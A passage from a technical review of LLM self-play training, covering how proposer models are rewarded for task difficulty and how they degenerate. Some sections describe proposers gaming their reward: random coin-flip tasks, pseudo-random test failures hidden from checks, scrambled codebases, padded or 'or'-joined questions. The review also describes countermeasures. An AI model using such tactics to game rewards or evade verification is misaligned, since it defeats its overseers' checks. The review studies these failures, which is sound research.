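To find the maximum, write q for 1 − p, so that the expression becomes q − qⁿ. Its slope is 1 − nqⁿ⁻¹, which is zero when q = n^(−1/(n−1)). The best-paid probability of success is:

p = 1 − n^(−1/(n−1))

For two attempts this is 0.5, for eight about 0.26, for 16 about 0.17, and for 64 about 0.06. Taking more attempts at each problem therefore pushes the proposer toward harder problems, even though the reward formula stays the same:

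| True probability of success | Expected reward, 8 attempts | Expected reward, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With 64 attempts, a task that the solver completes once in a hundred tries earns the proposer nearly as much reward, on average, as one that it completes half the time. A designer might increase the number of attempts only to measure the solve rate more accurately, but this would also change what the proposer learns to write. The average reward for 64 attempts is highest at p = 0.064. If the solver still trained in groups of eight, about 59% of its groups on such a task would contain no success, and under GRPO it would learn nothing from them.

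PAIRED's regret estimate has the same average when its two solvers are equally good and success earns 1, so the levels that earn the generator the highest reward also get harder as the antagonist makes more runs.

The other formulas don't shift in this way. The *R-Zero* reward is symmetric about one half, so with a real verifier its average would be highest at p = 0.5 for any number of attempts. The average of s(1 − s) is p(1 − p) multiplied by (n − 1)/n, so it also peaks at 0.5. With a real verifier, the average reward under the rule in *Self-Questioning Language Models* would be the probability that a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure. With eight attempts, that probability is above one half for every p from 0.1 to 0.9, so the rule gives the proposer little reason to prefer one difficulty over another within a wide range.

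### R-Zero's loop and its gains

*R-Zero* makes two copies of one starting model and trains them separately. One iteration goes as follows:

1. The solver stays fixed while GRPO trains the proposer, called the challenger. The challenger's reward is the formula above minus a penalty for near-copies in the same batch, with a minimum of 0.
2. The trained challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each of them ten times.
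3. A filter keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the pseudo-label.
4. The challenger stays fixed while GRPO trains the solver on the remaining questions.

The solve rate here determines both the challenger's reward and, through the filter, which questions reach the solver, whereas *Absolute Zero* uses it only as a reward. Removing the filter lowered a 4B model's average from 49.1 to 47.4 on mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 on general reasoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that the filter also removes bad questions, because low agreement often means that the question is ambiguous or the pseudo-label is unreliable.

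As a control, they trained the solver on questions from an untrained challenger. The table gives mathematics averages after three iterations. OctoThinker is a family of models based on Llama.

| Starting model | Before | Untrained challenger | Trained challenger | Added by training the challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 1.6 |
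| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 1.5 |

Training the proposer helped in all four cases, and on Qwen3-4B it helped much more than in *Absolute Zero*. But the challenger's training also includes the penalty for near-copies, so the last column doesn't show the effect of the solve-rate formula alone.

Most of the gain seems to have come in the first iteration, after which the 4B model was 3.7 points above the control and the 8B model 1.5 points above. Adding these gains to the control scores in the table gives about 48.7 and 53.6, so the second and third iterations together added only 1.2 and 0.1 points. These estimates are rough because Huang and colleagues give different final scores elsewhere, 49.1 for the 4B model and 54.7 for the 8B model. The reported gains are all positive, but their sizes differ even more for the 8B model's general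 reasoning, where the results table implies 2.5 points, the text gives 5.1, and their project page gives 3.8.

Every model eventually got worse with further iterations. A 0.6B model peaked after the first iteration and the 4B model after the third. The pseudo-labels also became less accurate as the questions got harder, so the solver was learning from more wrong answers.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* reports gains without using a reward that peaks at one difficulty. A 3B model improved from 79% to 95% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A coder model of the same size improved from 32% to 39% on programming problems. In the arithmetic runs, the first question was a sum such as 563 + 247 − 189, and 20 steps later the proposer was combining division, brackets and a cube. A version trained with a format reward in place of the main reward still reached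 55% on linear equations, so much of that gain may have come from learning to present answers properly. The same version reached only 83% on multiplication, so more of that gain is attributable to self-play.

### Does the target difficulty matter?

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested how much the shape of the reward matters by changing it, using the *Absolute Zero* code and the 3B and 7B Qwen2.5-Coder models.

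They first checked whether the proposer's questions became harder. They took 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and had two fixed 7B models, the original and the trained one, answer each question eight times. Questions from later stages had lower solve rates. Because the models answering them didn't change, the questions themselves must have become harder, so the proposer had not settled into writing easy problems.

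Chae and colleagues then replaced the *Absolute Zero* reward with the *R-Zero* formula. With eight attempts, the success probability that earns the highest reward rises from about 0.26 to 0.5, so the *R-Zero* formula favors easier questions. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that *R-Zero*'s gains come from other parts of its system, and the results without its filter also support this. A 2% difference in one system suggests that the exact target isn't critical, but it is too small to show that a target of one quarter is better than one half.

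Wei and colleagues went further and removed the solve rate from the proposer's reward, so a bug earned 1 if it passed the checks and −1 if it didn't. The full reward was only slightly better, an advantage they call "largely negligible". They suggest that the solve rate is too noisy, and that the proposer can learn little from a single number about which features made a bug hard. For a task with a true success rate of one half, the solve rate over eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.18, so the *Absolute Zero* reward for that task will often be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. Wei and colleagues also point out that problems outside the ideal range slow training but don't harm the solver.

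The instructions to the proposer made a clearer difference. When told only to create bugs, the proposer tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned the least. Telling the proposer to remove large pieces of code gave better results, and adding instructions to reverse past changes to the codebase worked best. The most effective protection against easy bugs was therefore a prompt that described harder ones, and writing such a prompt depends on a person knowing what a useful bug looks like.

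Wei and colleagues also trained a solver only on valid, solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and it did worse than one trained alongside a proposer. They attribute the difference partly to new bugs, which change as the model changes, and partly to what the model learns by creating them. The full system gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems, and stayed ahead of a version trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests.

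Even a perfectly measured solve rate doesn't indicate what a question is about. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) builds on *R-Zero* to train a model that uses tools to answer questions about images. It criticises the uncertainty reward because a solver can be uncertain about a question that doesn't require a tool, and practising that question may not improve the solver's tool use.

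### New abilities or more reliable ones?

A higher score can mean that the solver has learned to solve new problems, or that it now succeeds more often on problems it could already solve occasionally. Chae and colleagues distinguished the two using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 40%, pass@1 rises by 30 percentage points, but pass@50 can hardly change because it was already above 99%. An improvement at large k therefore requires success on problems that the starting model almost never solved.

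The trained models did better than their starting models at small k and worse at large k, though the difference at large k wasn't statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve.

Chae and colleagues also argue that *Absolute Zero* can't go beyond the starting model in principle. The model learns only from answers it produces, so an answer with zero probability never receives a reward and stays at zero. Language models usually give even very unlikely answers a small positive probability, so this strict version rarely applies. In a second version, one limited update can increase the total probability of very unlikely answers only by a bounded factor, but that factor could compound over hundreds of updates. The argument also treats each question separately, whereas a curriculum is supposed to help because practice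 on one question improves the answers to others. The measured pass@k results are better evidence of a limit than the proof.

These results come from small and medium-sized models. *Absolute Zero* reports results for models of 3B to 14B parameters, *R-Zero* for models of 0.6B to 8B, *Self-Questioning Language Models* for 3B models, and Self-play SWE-RL for a 32B model. In *Absolute Zero*, gains increased with size among the coder models, but in *R-Zero* the 4B Qwen model gained more than the 8B one, so the effect at a much larger scale is hard to predict. Several of the Self-play SWE-RL researchers work at Meta, and they started from one of its open research models, so their paper documents a large AI developer training a proposer. None of these papers reports using a trained proposer to build a frontier model.

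## Problems that are hard but teach nothing

A solve rate of one half is meant to indicate that a task is at the edge of the solver's ability, but a task with a random answer can have the same solve rate. An example is predicting the output of a program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random each time it runs. The solve rate on that task stays at one half however much the solver improves at everything else. R-Zero's reward formula is highest at that solve rate, so the proposer could keep setting this task forever and never get a higher reward for a useful one.

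Because the measured solve rate varies a little, guessing a fair coin flip earns an average reward of about 0.75 over ten attempts, which is still the highest average the formula allows. With eight attempts, the *Absolute Zero* rule gives the highest average reward at a solve rate of about one quarter. The best random task under that rule is therefore guessing the roll of a four-sided die, which earns an average of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the coin.

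R-Zero has no verifier and measures only how far the solver's answers agree. If the solver guesses at random on a question about a coin flip, the question passes R-Zero's filter about 89% of the time, and the solver then trains on whichever answer was more common. Once the solver learns to say "heads" every time, its answers agree completely and the proposer gets no more reward for that question. The proposer then needs new questions on which the solver still guesses.

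Researchers still use this reward. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) adopts it on the assumption that 50% agreement marks questions near the limit of the solver's competence, but a coin toss breaks that assumption. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for disagreement among several variants of the solver. Variants that guess at random will often disagree too, so the added reward doesn't exclude a coin toss.

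### A proposer that can always win

Wei and colleagues make the coin-toss argument about language models in an appendix to their work on software bugs. They write that enough self-play in Go or chess can be expected to lead to superhuman skill, because each player improves by exploiting the rules more fully. In the game between proposer and solver, however, a sufficiently capable proposer can exploit the rules so well that the solver learns nothing useful.

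The simplest strategy is open to a proposer that may edit the tests. It adds a test that passes with probability p and fails otherwise, and sets p to whatever earns the most. Wei and colleagues then go through the obvious checks and find a way around each:

| Check | How the proposer could get around it |
|---|---|
| The test must give the same result every time | Calculate a pseudo-random number from the text of the solver's code, so that the same code always gets the same result but different solutions get different ones |
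| The original, correct code must pass | Add an exception for code identical to the original |
| The proposer may not change the tests | Put the random failure in the program itself, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it |

The first strategy works only if the solver's attempts differ from one another. Wei and colleagues say the third is hard to rule out in theory as long as the proposer can write arbitrary programs. They present all three as theoretical and add that a proposer unaware of its own training setup might never design them, however intelligent it was.

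Their system blocks some of these strategies. It restores the original test files before grading a repair, which removes any random test planted there. It also reverts each changed file separately and rejects the bug unless each reversion makes at least one failing test pass. This makes it harder to scramble the whole codebase, because a file that has only been made hard to read doesn't cause a test to fail. However, the proposer also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their output, and in principle either could hide a random step that decides the result.

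### Adjusting a single kind of difficulty

A proposer can also earn its reward from problems that are deterministic and have correct answers. Wei and colleagues describe a "tunnel-vision" proposer that finds one feature that controls difficulty and adjusts only that. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the proposer can lengthen the numbers until the solve rate is right, and lengthen them again whenever the solver improves.

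A proposer can also chain problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver succeeds on each problem 80% of the time, independently, it completes a chain of three about 51% of the time and a chain of six about 26%. When its success on each problem rises to 90%, the proposer needs a chain of 13 to bring the solve rate back to about 25%. The solver learns something from these tasks at first, but it never practises a wider range of skills.

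The researchers conclude that this kind of self-play should not be run to its limit. They recommend basing the proposer's tasks on large, varied collections of real code or documents, and keeping the proposer close to the behaviour its initial instructions produce.

### A reward for relevance as well as difficulty

Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for long enough to see a proposer drift in this way. Their solver had to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems in Lean, and they measured the cumulative solve rate, meaning the share of targets it had proved at least once. The solver and proposer both started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that had already had extensive training in writing Lean proofs. A third copy, called the Guide, judged the proposer's theorems. One round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, goes as follows:

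1. For each target that the solver hasn't yet proved, the proposer sees the target and writes one simpler, related theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and the Lean compiler checks the proofs.
3. The Guide scores each new theorem against its target.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs, leaving out any theorem it proved more than half the time. The proposer trains on a separate reward.

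The proposer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

The first factor depends on the solve rate:

R_solve = 0 if s = 0, or if s is in the top 30% of the batch

R_solve = 1 − s otherwise

The upper cut-off is relative to the solver's results on the batch. If the solver does badly overall, a theorem that it proves in three of eight attempts can count as too easy.

For the second factor, the Guide gives three marks. Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion runs from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

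R_guide = 0 if complexity is 3 or 4

R_guide = max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)) otherwise

Suppose a theorem has relevance 4, a simple conclusion and no unnecessary assumptions, and the solver proves it in two of eight attempts. The proposer's reward is R_solve multiplied by the Guide's score, or 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. An equally relevant theorem whose conclusion strings together several unrelated statements gets a score of zero from the Guide. Its difficulty can't make up for that, so the proposer earns nothing even if the solver proves it only once and R_solve is 0.875. The algorithm then rescales the rewards in each batch to lie between 0 and 1.

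After 200 rounds, the 7B solver had proved more of the targets than a 671B version of the same model did in four attempts per target. The smaller model had far more attempts and was training on these very targets, so the larger model's result is only a reference point. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets, without a proposer, is more informative. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate where the cumulative solve rate would level off, and this estimate was 7% higher with self-play. Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million model outputs. Self-play proved almost 10% of those, though with twice as many outputs.

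### What the proposer wrote without the Guide

The researchers then removed parts of the method:

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Proposer trains | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most; fitted ceiling 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | No | Yes | Second; fitted ceiling 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Third, still above ordinary reinforcement learning |
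| No targets shown | No | No | Yes | No more than ordinary reinforcement learning |

Without the Guide, after about 4 million outputs, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could prove. But over 80% of its theorems now had conclusions made of statements joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. The solver had more training problems than under the full method but proved fewer targets.

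Bailey and colleagues don't explain why the proposer settled on "or". One possible reason is that extra clauses lower the solve rate without requiring harder mathematics, much as extra digits do in a multiplication. To prove "A or B or C", the solver has to prove only one of the three, but it must first find out which one it can prove.

The change in the theorems is large and easy to see, but how much it hurts performance is much less certain. When the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the main run's data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that. The ceiling is 1.6 points higher with the Guide. If each of the two ceilings has an independent error of 1.1 points, their difference has an error of about 1.6 points, as large as the advantage itself. Refitting one run also doesn't measure how much a second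 run would differ. The version with the Guide was ahead at every stage of training, a comparison that doesn't depend on the fitted curve, but the score is cumulative, so an early lead can persist to the end.

Showing the proposer a target seems to matter more. The second and fourth versions in the table both reward the proposer only for the solve rate and differ in whether its prompt contains an unproved target. With a target, self-play clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning even though the theorems degenerated. Without one, the proposer still wrote plenty of theorems at a suitable difficulty, but they didn't help the solver prove any more of the targets. This is probably the clearest evidence in the paper that an intermediate solve rate doesn't make a problem useful.

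The Guide's success in keeping the theorems tidy should also be discounted somewhat, because Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's theorems, picked out flaws and told the Guide to mark those flaws down. The instructions explicitly mention conclusions joined by "or", so it would be surprising if such conclusions had remained common. A longer run might turn up a flaw that the instructions don't cover. The researchers expect that a fixed Guide won't be enough for the hardest problems, and suggest training it to recognise theorems that soon lead to a proof of their target.

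They also found that, as the solver approached its first proof of a target, it trained on more of the theorems written for that target. This would happen if the theorems were useful stepping stones, but also if the solver were simply getting better at that area of mathematics, which would bring both the target and the easier theorems within reach.

### When the solver stops varying its answers

The proposer's reward can also disappear when the solver changes. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the answers that have worked, so its attempts at a problem become more alike. Researchers use entropy to measure how spread out the probability is, and call a rapid drop in entropy "entropy collapse".

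If a solver gives nearly the same answer eight times, it is right every time or wrong every time. Most solve rates are then 0 or 1, where R_solve is zero. The proposer gets zero reward for almost every theorem it writes, so it has no information about which ones were closer to a useful difficulty.

Bailey and colleagues produced this failure by changing only how they trained the solver. They used CISPO, which, like GRPO, scores each attempt against others at the same problem. CISPO made the solver's entropy collapse quickly. The proposer stopped learning, and the fitted ceiling was essentially the same as for CISPO without a proposer. Their usual method trains only on correct proofs of theorems that the solver proves at most half the time. With that method, entropy stayed stable and the proposer learned to propose problems with a range of solve rates.

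The effect may run in both directions, since the researchers think a steady supply of new theorems also helped keep the solver's answers varied. They suggest CISPO could still work with an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A collapsed solver would also make random tasks relatively more attractive in a system that allowed them. If the solver always answers "heads", a verifier that tosses a coin still gives a solve rate of one half, while every non-random problem earns zero reward.

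### Longer questions and a few human examples

An overlong conclusion in Lean is at least a valid theorem, but questions in ordinary language can become harder simply by becoming wordier. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, reran R-Zero and found that its questions grew excessively long. To track difficulty, they had a fixed 8B model answer questions from different stages of training and graded it against a stronger model's answers. The fixed model made more and more mistakes on questions from later stages.

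Yu and colleagues attribute most of this rise to longer questions rather than deeper reasoning, and call it reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by shortening the questions and measuring their difficulty again.

R-Few keeps R-Zero's reward but changes the proposer's prompt. Each prompt includes zero to five human-made example questions, drawn from 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. The proposer's questions then stayed steady in length while their difficulty continued to rise. The scores below are averages over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the whole collection.

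| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

A few thousand examples therefore help a lot, but the scores don't show how much they helped the proposer, because the solver also trains directly on the human questions, which carry extra weight in its reward. R-Few's proposer also gets a short warm-up on the required format, and removing it lowered the 8B model's mathematics average from 71.0 to 69.1.

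The steadier question length is better evidence that the prompt helped, since it is a property of the proposer's output and the reward formula is the same as in R-Zero. The warm-up may also have contributed. It's uncertain how long the effect would last, because the proposer trained for only 50 steps and the unchanged formula would still reward a question that was hard because of its length as much as one that needed careful reasoning.

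### A quality score for tasks with no verifier

Many instructions, such as a request to compare two styles of teaching, have no answer that a program can check. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to score responses to these instructions. A reward model is a network trained to predict how much people would like a response. The solver receives this score as its reward, and the proposer receives the negative of the solver's average score, which is another form of the simple reward for failure. A penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages the proposer from writing meaningless text that confuses the solver.

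The researchers give three examples of the proposer's instructions. After 500 training iterations, it generated a question about how a Montessori classroom differs from a traditional one. After 1,000, it generated a request for steps to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it generated a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver replied that both later requests were extremely difficult, if not impossible. Three examples can't establish a trend, but they show how easily a proposer can make tasks harder by adding constraints that nobody could meet.

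In some runs, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". They describe a failure of the solver and the reward model, in which the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even where code clearly didn't help, because one reward model gave those answers a high score.

They therefore added a quality score. A fixed copy of the starting model reads each instruction and response and awards up to seven points, two for a clear instruction and five for a clear and useful response. If V is the solver's average score from the reward model and V_Q is the average quality score, the proposer's reward becomes:

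R = −V + V_Q

The solver's reward also includes the quality score, so both roles are now rewarded for good exchanges. The researchers found that with this addition, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely". However, five of the seven points depend on the response, so the proposer loses quality points whenever the solver answers badly. This gives the proposer some incentive to choose easier instructions.

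The versions were compared by how often a trained 3B model's responses beat the starting model's, as judged by GPT-4o. A model identical to the starting one would win a third of the time.

| Training begins from | Before self-play | Without the quality score | With the quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

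The score made almost no difference in the first setting. In the second, self-play slightly hurt performance without the score but improved it when the score was used. Even then, performance fell on some kinds of request, including those typical of chatbot users, and the researchers suspect the proposer's orderly style of instruction was responsible. They ran these comparisons with a more reliable reward model than the one behind the Python answers, so the results don't measure how well the score prevents that failure.

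### Leaving the proposer untrained

If training teaches the proposer to exploit its reward, one solution is not to train it. When AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, practises on variations of a hard problem, a fixed Gemini model writes the variations.

Bailey and colleagues tested the same idea by freezing their proposer. The frozen proposer did not drift into writing long "or" statements, but it produced fewer useful theorems as the solver learned to prove nearly all of the proposer's usual ones. Once no useful theorems are left, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. The frozen proposer did worse than the trained proposer without a Guide, so over these 200 rounds a fixed range of problems hurt training more than degenerate problems did.

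R-Few reports a similar result. In its results table, removing the proposer's training lowered the 8B model's average by 3.0 points in mathematics and 1.5 in general reasoning. The paper's text gives these losses as 1.9 and 1.0, which are the figures for removing the warm-up, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain.

There is also a middle course, which is to train the proposer against a solver that doesn't change and then freeze it. Fan, Ye and Lin (2026), in *DARC*, do this with labels for difficulty. Their proposer receives a document and a target solve rate τ of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, and writes a question about the document. A fixed solver answers the question eight times without seeing the document, which gives the solve rate s. The answer key is the most common answer from a solver that does see it. The proposer earns:

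r = 1 − |s − τ| if the document supports the question

r = −1 otherwise

A question labelled "hard" that the fixed solver gets right half the time earns 1 − |0.5 − 0.2| = 0.7. The label determines which solve rate earns the most, so this reward doesn't favour a single difficulty as the earlier ones did. Once trained, the proposer writes a complete set of questions, and the solver being trained works through them from easy to hard.

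Fan and colleagues chose a fixed solver because changes in the solver can make what the proposer just learned out of date. Suppose the solver gets a question right 38% of the time. R-Zero's reward then pushes the proposer toward easier questions. If the solver's next update raises its success on the same question to 62%, the proposer should have moved toward harder ones. They prove that, in a simplified model, such an update lowers the proposer's next reward if the question's difficulty lies between the solver's old and new ability. The proof shows that a single step can go the wrong way, but it doesn't show that training as a whole must fail. When they reran R-Zero, the difficulty of its questions swung back and forth. The fourth proposer's questions were easier than the third's for every version of the solver, and the fifth's were harder again.

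DARC averaged 52.2 with the 4B model and 56.3 with the 8B model, well above R-Zero on the same nine tests. Much of the improvement may come from the documents. When Fan and colleagues trained the 4B model only to predict the text of the same documents, its mathematics average rose by 9.8 points, compared with 13.6 for DARC. Replacing the trained proposer with an ordinary untrained model lowered scores by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning, so the proposer's training contributed fairly little.

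Fixed labels keep the proposer's target from changing, but they still reward a solve rate. If a document mentions which of two towns held a fair in a certain year, a solver without the document can only guess, and the question gets the maximum reward at τ = 0.5. The solver could learn that one fact from the question, but nothing about reasoning. The labels also measure difficulty only for the original solver. A question it got right 20% of the time may be trivial for its successor, and a frozen proposer cannot detect the change.

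## Problems that repeat

A question can have a correct answer and a suitable solve rate and still teach the solver nothing, because the solver has already practised hundreds like it. Rewards based on the solve rate miss this, since they score each problem separately. Suppose a share w₁ of the proposer's output is one kind of problem, which earns r₁ on average, a share w₂ is a second kind, which earns r₂, and so on. The proposer's average reward is:

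w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

If one kind of problem earns the proposer a reward of 0.9 and every other kind earns 0.8, the proposer gets the highest average reward by setting the first kind every time. This holds however small the difference in reward is. Policy-gradient training keeps making the first kind more probable because it keeps earning more than average. When Chae and colleagues ran the *Absolute Zero* code, the model's entropy fell during self-play, and it fell more slowly when the proposer role received no training.

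### How repetition makes problems easy

The kind of problem that earns the proposer the most reward changes as the solver learns. Suppose the solver gets half of its divisibility questions right, so each earns the proposer R-Zero's full reward of 1. After a round of practice, the solve rate rises to 0.9 and the reward falls to 0.2. A geometry question with a solve rate of 0.3 now earns 0.6, so training shifts the proposer toward geometry. While the solver practises geometry, it may forget some divisibility. If its solve rate on divisibility drops to 0.6, those questions earn 0.8, which is again more than geometry earns. The proposer can alternate between the two without ever setting a third kind of problem.

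*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports runs of R-Zero's loop in which the questions became easy very early. Between the first and second rounds, the average score for the proposer's questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with a 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with an 8B model. The paper calls this score "mean difficulty" but compares it with the filter's upper limit on solver accuracy, so a higher score appears to mean an easier question. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of the 8B proposer's questions fell within the difficulty range the filter accepts. Several measures of variety stopped improving at the same early point, which fits the account above but doesn't prove that repetition made the questions easy.

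Yu and colleagues had found the opposite trend in R-Zero, where a fixed model made more mistakes on later questions. Both results could be right, because R-Zero treats a question as easy if the solver keeps giving the same wrong answer.

### A penalty that misses most of the repetition

R-Zero's penalty for near-copies groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a score for overlapping sequences of words, and subtracts from each question's reward the share of the batch that its group makes up. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found two gaps in this penalty:

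- It compares questions only within a batch, so the proposer can reuse a question from an earlier round at no cost.
- It compares only wording. A question about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and motorcycles and their wheels, but the solver can answer both with the same pair of equations.

As R-Zero's penalty fell over five rounds, repetition rose by other measures. GPT-4o judged whether each new question duplicated any of the three most similar earlier ones, and the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These percentages are probably too high, because the instructions told GPT-4o to count questions with the same core method as duplicates and to lean toward "duplicate" when in doubt. The number of earlier questions also grows each round, which makes a match more likely even if the proposer hasn't changed.

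A later paper, *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about wording. In it, another model grouped 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round training questions by mathematical task. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and BLEU had split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 22% of a batch, each of its questions receives a penalty of 0.22 when the type is treated as one group, but only 0.01 when it is split into 22 equal groups.

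### R-Diverse: remembering how earlier questions were solved

R-Diverse changes both the comparison and the period it covers. For each new question:

1. A coding model translates the question into a short Python function that solves it, using neutral variable names and moving the numbers into the function's inputs.
2. A second model turns the function into a vector. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way.
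3. The penalty for repetition within a batch uses this similarity instead of BLEU.
4. A memory holds the vectors of questions from earlier rounds that passed the difficulty filter. The proposer pays a second penalty for similarity to them.

If m is the new question's highest similarity to any stored question and a is its average similarity to all of them, the memory penalty is:

P = ½ max(0, m − 0.5) + ½ max(0, a − 0.25)

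The first term discourages copying one earlier question, and the second discourages questions that resemble many earlier ones. The proposer receives min(s, 1 − s), which is half of R-Zero's reward as given earlier, minus the two penalties. Suppose a question has a solve rate of 0.5, a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and an average similarity of 0.45. Its memory penalty is 0.2 + 0.1, which leaves a reward of 0.2. An unfamiliar question with a solve rate of 0.3 and no penalty receives a higher reward, 0.3, even though its difficulty is further from the target.

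The solver also sees old questions again, which make up 30% of its training set, to reduce forgetting. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics tests with Qwen3 models:

| Round | R-Zero, 4B | R-Diverse, 4B | R-Zero, 8B | R-Diverse, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 42.6 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| 5 | 42.9 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

After three rounds, R-Diverse was ahead of R-Zero by only 1.6 and 0.7 points. Most of its final advantage on the 4B model arose because R-Zero later lost nearly all its earlier gain. R-Diverse improved in every round, though 6.4 points of the 4B model's 10-point gain came in the first.

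Removing the whole memory mechanism lowered the 4B model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1. Removing only the old training questions lowered it by 1.4, so part of the benefit comes from the solver practising old questions again, not from the proposer's reward. New questions stayed at the target difficulty for the current solver, which got between 47% and 51% of a sample right in each round, judged against GPT-4o's answers. The questions became harder for any fixed solver.

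### Prism: extra pay for neglected topics

*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) rewards coverage directly. Its method, Prism, first divides mathematics into 128 fixed clusters. An embedding model turns about 12,500 problems from the MATH training set into vectors, and a standard algorithm groups them. During training, Prism assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a slowly decaying count of the questions in each cluster, which carries over from round to round. Racanière and colleagues' coverage loss also spread a proposer's goals more widely, but Prism's count gives the proposer a record of which clusters its earlier questions fell into.

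If n is the count for the question's cluster and n̄ is the average count, the proposer earns:

r = g(s) × (1 + 5e^(−n/n̄))

The difficulty term, g(s), is 1 at a solve rate of 0.75, falls linearly on either side, and is 0 below 0.5 or above 0.9. At the ideal difficulty, a question scores 6 in a cluster with no visits, about 2.8 in one with the average number of visits, and about 1.0 in one with five times the average. A trivial question scores 0 in every cluster because the formula multiplies the bonus by the difficulty term instead of adding the two.

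With a 4B Qwen3 model, Prism's questions covered 107 of the 128 clusters. R-Zero's questions covered 65, fewer than the untrained model's 89, and 951 of R-Zero's questions fell into a single cluster made up almost entirely of polynomial-divisibility problems.

The effect on the solver was much smaller. The coverage reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 from R-Zero's 79.6% to 80.5%, a gain of about four of its 500 problems. Starting each round's proposer from the latest solver as well raised it to 81.0%. Changing the weight on the bonus from 5 to 1 lowered accuracy to 78.3%, and changing it to 8 lowered accuracy to 78.8%, both below R-Zero. The reported gain therefore depends on using the weight that did best on this same test.

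### OCNR: what is new to the solver

*OCNR* (2026), short for One-Class Novelty Rewards, measures a problem's novelty from the solver's internal representation of it. A small network, the "seen detector", learns to recognise problems the solver has already trained on, and the proposer gets a lower reward for problems the detector scores as familiar. This could catch a reworded problem if the solver represents both versions in nearly the same way.

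The detector keeps one central point among the representations of past training questions and scores a new question by its distance from that point. *OCNR* reports that the method prevents the usual decline on mathematics and coding tests. *Questioning the Questions* reimplemented the method from its published description and got a best score of 49.6 with a 4B Qwen3 model, compared with 49.1 for R-Zero. With OctoThinker-3B, the method scored 28.1 and R-Zero 28.3. The method therefore improved peak scores little or not at all, although its main purpose is to prevent the decline afterwards.

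### Vocabulary dropout: taking words away

Dineen and colleagues leave R-Zero's reward unchanged and restrict what the proposer can write. Their method, vocabulary dropout, removes a random 15% or 25% of the tokens (words or parts of words) the proposer can choose from, choosing a new set to remove for each batch. It does this both while training the proposer and while generating questions for the solver, but always keeps the tokens needed for formatting.

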